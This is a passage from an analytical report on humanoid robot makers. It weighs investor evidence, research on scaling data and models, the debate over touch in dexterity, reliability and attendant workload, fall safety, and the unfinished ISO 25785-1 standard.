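These investors deserve to be taken seriously, partly because they can judge the machines better than a bank that sees a presentation and forecasts. Google DeepMind's engineers work with Apollo, Mercedes-Benz has tried it in its factories, and Schaeffler can watch Digit on its own production lines. A supplier that owns shares may also reserve scarce parts for a young company or give it more time to pay, and a customer that owns shares may tolerate early faults. Shareholders also do not always buy the robots. Amazon's pilots of Digit, for example, ended without a known large order.

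The same access can lead an investor to overpay for shares. Mercedes-Benz, for example, may learn early which factory jobs a humanoid can do. That knowledge would be useful even if Apptronik's shares became worthless, because Mercedes could use it to buy better robots from another maker. For a company of its size, a small stake may also be a cheap way to get attention from Apptronik's engineers and an early place in the queue for robots.

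How much this distorts a valuation depends on how much of the round came from such investors. If commercial partners provided only a tenth of a round and financial investors freely paid the same price for the rest, the partners' motives would hardly matter. None of the three private companies has published the split. In Apptronik's round, the Qatar Investment Authority had no known product to sell to the company or factory to automate, so its investment is stronger evidence for the valuation than Google's. NEURA's lead investor, Tether, has products that it wants in the robots.

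Orders at full price from customers that hold no shares would be much better evidence. Agility has little such evidence so far, because its $300 million order and most of its 2025 revenue came from investors or a related party. But Toyota's Canadian subsidiary, which is not known to own shares in Agility, has contracted for seven robots. At $8,500 a month each, they would bring in $714,000 a year, more than three times what Agility earned from deployments and services in 2025. Agility's 2027 accounts should therefore show fairly clearly whether such customers pay the planned price.

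BMW is a comparable test for Figure. It is not known to own a stake in the company, and by October 2026 it had tried the robots in three successive years without keeping any in production. A paid order from BMW for even 50 robots over several years would be better evidence of what the robots are worth than another $1 billion from Nvidia. For Apptronik, the equivalent would be a binding order from GXO after the trials, at a price that covers the cost of the robots. NEURA could provide some evidence now by disclosing how much of its order book comes from Schaeffler, Bosch and its other shareholders, and how much of the rest is firm.

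## Whether the robots can do the work

Few customers pay full price for a humanoid yet, so much of the evidence on what the robots could do comes from research. Investors valued the companies on the assumption that spending on data and computing will produce robots that can work near people and do many tasks reliably with little human help. In 2026 several research groups measured how much a robot's success rate improves with more data and larger models.

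### More data

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026), by the research team of the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot, reports the broadest of these tests. The team trained four versions of a model on different amounts of data and tested each on 100 short tasks, such as picking, pouring, folding and closing a zip. Each version attempted every task ten times on each of two robots. The rooms, lighting and objects were new to the model, and it got no practice on the tasks.

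| Hours of training data | Success on the main robot | Success on a robot that supplied under 2% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

More data clearly helped, even on a robot that little of it came from, and the improvement had not levelled off at 30,000 hours. Part of the gain may come from longer training, because AgiBot did not give each version the same amount of computing. All four versions started from components already trained on more than 30,000 hours of video and robot movements, so the version in the first row was trained on far more than 300 hours in total.

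A success rate of 44% is still far too low for paid work, and it is hard to estimate how much data it would take to reach 99%. The odds of success would have to rise about 125-fold, from 0.79 to 1 up to 99 to 1. On the main robot, a hundred times as much data nearly quadrupled the odds. If that trend continued, reaching 99% would take more than ten million times the current amount of data. Comparing skills gives a much lower estimate. Skills with ten times as many hours of data had about seven times the odds of success, and at that rate 300 times the current amount, or roughly nine million hours, would be enough. But operators may have recorded the easier skills more often, which would exaggerate the effect of data. The estimates are too far apart for any forecast to be very reliable.

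The comparison between skills supports building training sites such as Apptronik's Robot Park and NEURA's gyms, where a company can choose what to record. AgiBot had only 16 hours of data on zips, and its robots failed all 240 attempts to close one. Figure takes in nine million hours of phone video in about eleven weeks, but AgiBot trained these four versions mainly on recordings that include a robot's own movements.

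A maker would normally also train its robot on the customer's task. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, did this with a model already trained on about 20,000 hours of robot data. They gave it 130 demonstrations of each of 100 tasks on each type of robot. In 22,500 trials comparing it with three other models, it had the highest average success rate, at 16.9%. On a two-legged humanoid from Leju, with its base and waist fixed in place, it succeeded 15.6% of the time. It reached 89% on a different set of tasks in simulation.

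Results also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports 92.5% success on short, familiar, one-armed tasks, with ten trials of each. A company could therefore publish a very high or low success rate for the same robot.

### Larger models

Larger models may need less robot data. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected models already trained on images and text to the same kind of movement controller. The models had between 2 billion and 552 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. In one set of simulated tasks, the largest model succeeded 87.8% of the time after 10 demonstrations per task, while a model with 2 billion parameters reached 85.6% after 50.

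The researchers also had a real two-armed robot plug in a phone charger. With the charger near its usual place, the robot succeeded in nine of ten trials with the largest model and four of ten with the small one. When they moved the charger or the power strip, it succeeded in eight of 15 trials with the largest model and five of 15 with the small one. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, about 23% of the time, so the second result is only weak evidence that the largest model is better.

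Size may not be the only cause of the improvement, because the largest model also belonged to a different family from the others and received more image detail. It averaged 45% in simulated tests with changed objects and surroundings, but the two models with 32 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion. A smaller model already trained on a lot of robot data plugged in the charger eight times out of ten, nearly matching the largest.

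The largest model also needs four data-centre GPUs. At an assumed $3 an hour each, they would cost $12 an hour, almost as much as a Digit 5, which costs $14 an hour if it works 20 hours every day. Several robots could share the GPUs, but the robots would then depend on a network connection.

Fine work needs much more data than rough work. In simulation, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, had a robot arm push a square peg into a hole. The failure rate followed a power law:

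failure rate = constant × (number of demonstrations)^a

The failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, with an exponent of −0.72 when there were 10 millimetres of clearance and −0.19 when there were 4. Halving the failures would therefore take 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 millimetres and 38 times as many at 4. Better hardware can replace some of this data. For example, a camera on the robot's wrist made tighter fits possible.

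### Brooks's argument about touch

In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the companies were collecting the wrong data. He wrote that neural networks learned to recognise speech and images and to write text only after engineers had found good ways to prepare each kind of data. Speech software, for example, splits sound into frequency bands, a method that grew out of work on telephone networks. People have long recorded and transmitted sound and pictures, but they have no comparable technology for touch.

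Brooks then argued that skilled hands depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment he describes, a woman took seven seconds to pick up a match and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand. A video of this task would not record the pressure or slipping she responds to.

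Teleoperation has a similar problem, because the operator usually feels little of what the robot touches. Brooks quotes Benjie Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which lists four limits of robots trained this way: no force feedback at the wrist, little control of individual fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of only about one to three centimetres. Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had told journalists that March that a solution was only a few years away, according to Scientific American. Both men have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to humanoid makers and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

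Readers raised several objections under the essay. One pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work requires. Another reader argued that the match experiment is unfair because the woman in it had learned the task with a sense of touch and then lost that sense, while a machine that never had touch could learn to rely on other signals from the start. This is a good objection, and Brooks replied that he was not ruling out other sensors, only the idea that ordinary cameras are enough.

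### What robots have since done without touch

Holson had also proposed 15 household challenges, which he expected to take robots up to a year and a half. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within about three months, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, with simple grippers and no force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on vision alone. A camera near the fingers can record how the rubber tips and the object bend, and the model can infer the force from that.

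This is strong evidence against the claim that such tasks are impossible without touch sensors. But the robots were not yet reliable. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives an average success rate of 52%, after the company collected up to nine hours of data for most tasks. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. He thought each step towards working in new conditions took about ten times as much data.

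The result also gives little support to learning from videos of people, a method Figure increasingly relies on. Physical Intelligence trained its robots for these tasks on demonstrations by operators. A comparison model without earlier training on robot data completed none of the tasks.

Some tasks will remain difficult for robots that rely on cameras, such as Brooks's example of reaching into a bag and finding the right object without seeing it. Figure and NEURA seem to agree that touch is useful, since Figure 03 has sensors in its fingertips and NEURA's model takes in touch data. Moving plastic totes requires much less dexterity than housework. If Brooks is right about hands, Agility could still build a business on moving totes, but Figure's plans for housework would be in much more doubt.

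### One person for twenty robots

Suppose a robot performs one action, such as picking up a part, every ten seconds and succeeds 99% of the time. It performs 360 actions an hour and fails at 3.6 of them. Twenty robots would fail 72 times an hour, or once every 50 seconds. The table is for the case where an attendant has to fix every failure and needs two minutes for each.

| Success per action | Failures per robot per hour | Failures per hour for 20 robots | Attendant's work per hour |
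|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.6 | 72 | 144 minutes |
| 99.5% | 1.8 | 36 | 72 minutes |
| 99.8% | 0.72 | 14.4 | 29 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.36 | 7.2 | 14 minutes |

One person cannot do even 60 minutes of this work per hour without long delays, because failures come at random and several robots will sometimes be waiting at once. If the attendant should be busy half the time, the highest acceptable failure rate follows from:

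20 robots × 360 actions × failure rate × 2 minutes = 30 minutes

This gives a failure rate of about 0.21%, or a success rate of 99.8%. In a standard queueing model, each failure would stop a robot for about four minutes on average, and the robots would lose 5% of their working time.

The required success rate depends strongly on how long each failure takes to fix. If a remote operator could fix each one in 30 seconds, 99.2% would be enough. If each took ten minutes, for example because someone had to lift a fallen robot, the robots would need 99.96%. A rate of 99% would also be enough if the robots corrected four out of five failures themselves. Tests that count only the final result of a short trial show little about how well robots can do this.

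Few published figures can be compared with these rates. Agility puts Digit's accuracy at about 98% while on task. At an assumed 50 totes an hour, each robot would make one mistake an hour, and 20 robots would need 40 minutes of help each hour if none could correct its own mistakes. By the standard above, that is a little more than one attendant could handle.

RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot worked by itself 92% of the time. If a person had to control it for the other 8%, 20 such robots would need the equivalent of 1.6 full-time operators. None of the four humanoid makers appears to have published the average time between failures or how often people have to help its robots.

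The companies could provide this evidence quite easily. A robot that succeeds in ten trials out of ten might have a true success rate of only 74%, so the small trials common in research cannot establish a rate of 99.8%. Establishing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 successful actions in a row, or just over four hours at one action every ten seconds. One uncut recording of a working shift would therefore be more informative than many short demonstrations, although a customer would want to see the same result at several sites.

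### Why cutting the power is not enough

The robots also have to be safe for an attendant working near them. A fixed factory arm usually has brakes that hold its joints when the power goes off, but a two-legged robot needs its motors to balance, so it falls when they lose power.

Digit 5 weighs 284 pounds (129 kilograms), according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026). If a robot of its height fell like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 26 kilometres an hour. A real robot would probably fold at the joints and land more slowly, but it could still badly injure someone underneath.

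Keeping the motors on is also dangerous, because a robot that starts to lose its balance swings a leg quickly to catch itself, and the metal leg may hit anyone in the way. Brooks points out that small humanoids are a poor guide to this risk, because a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and falls twice as far, so its fall has about 16 times the energy. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, and he has kept away from walking Digits since one fell near him some years ago.

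The usual solution is a Category 1 stop, which cuts the power only after the machine has come to rest. The current Digit has such a stop, which keeps the motors on until the robot can halt without falling over, according to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This works if a person presses the emergency button while the robot is otherwise working properly. It may not help if the battery, a leg motor or the balance software fails, because the stop needs all of them.

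### Digit 5 without a fence

Earlier versions of Agility's Digit robot had to work behind barriers. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that a warehouse could not use 150 robots if each needed its own 10-by-20 enclosure (*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, carried by Claims Journal, 2026). If he meant feet, 150 enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet.

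Digit 5 is meant to work in the open by using sensors and AI software to notice people early, then stopping, moving away or sitting down. Lights and sounds warn people when it is about to move, and a separate safety controller backs up the main software. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the robot dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling makes it more stable and gives it less far to fall.

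The robot needs enough warning to kneel before a person comes within 1.8 metres, the distance it could cover in a fall. If the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot takes two seconds to notice them and kneel, it has to detect them from 5 metres away (1.6 × 2 + 1.8). Someone who came round a corner 3 metres away would reach the robot before it had finished kneeling.

Frequent stops would also make the robot less productive. If it stopped 40 times an hour for 15 seconds each, it would lose ten minutes of every hour, or 17% of its time. After charging is also counted, it would be working 76% of the time. To break even over two shifts, it would then have to work 11% to 31% faster than a person. Agility has not published how often Digit 5 stops at a busy site.

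The safety approvals so far are narrower than the plan. Digit passed a safety inspection by a federally recognised testing laboratory at a customer's site in November 2025, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026). The inspection came before Digit 5, and every Digit then in use worked in a caged or separate area, according to the same source.

The current Digit also has a safety controller for functions that meet "performance level d", according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. At this level, a safety function may fail dangerously about once in one to ten million hours. That is a demanding standard for an emergency stop, but it does not establish that a camera system will notice every person. If the system missed one person in 10,000 and 60 people an hour walked past, it would miss someone about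 once a week in continuous operation.

Agility is adding Nvidia's Halos safety system to its technology for detecting people. Controls, Drives & Automation reports that Nvidia's Halos inspection laboratory is accredited, which means the laboratory is competent to inspect robots, not that Digit has passed an inspection. As of early December 2026, Agility does not appear to have announced that Digit 5 is certified to work without fencing.

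### The unfinished standard

No published international standard covers industrial robots that must actively balance. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by the British industry association MTA, the existing standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of robots moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and a third covers robots outside industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover legged robots and wheeled ones that balance.

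The project is moving slowly. It was at the working-draft stage in June 2025, and by mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. National standards bodies normally have to vote on a later draft before ISO publishes a standard. New Market Pitch puts approval three to four years away. That may be too pessimistic for a draft already in committee, but the standard could easily come out after Digit 5, which is planned for general release around the end of 2027.

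Agility could sell the robot without the ISO 25785-1 standard if it and each customer assessed the risks at the site. This would be slower and more expensive, and insurers would have little to compare the robot with. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst told Stacker that an industry-wide standard is the best way for insurers to understand the risk. If published, ISO 25785-1 would cover only the robot. A second part, on installing such robots in a workplace, has yet to be developed.

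The standard also applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover the robots Figure plans to lease to households. Homes contain children, pets and stairs, and nobody there has had safety training. Hurst thinks humanoids will take more than ten years to reach homes, much longer than Figure's Brett Adcock hopes.
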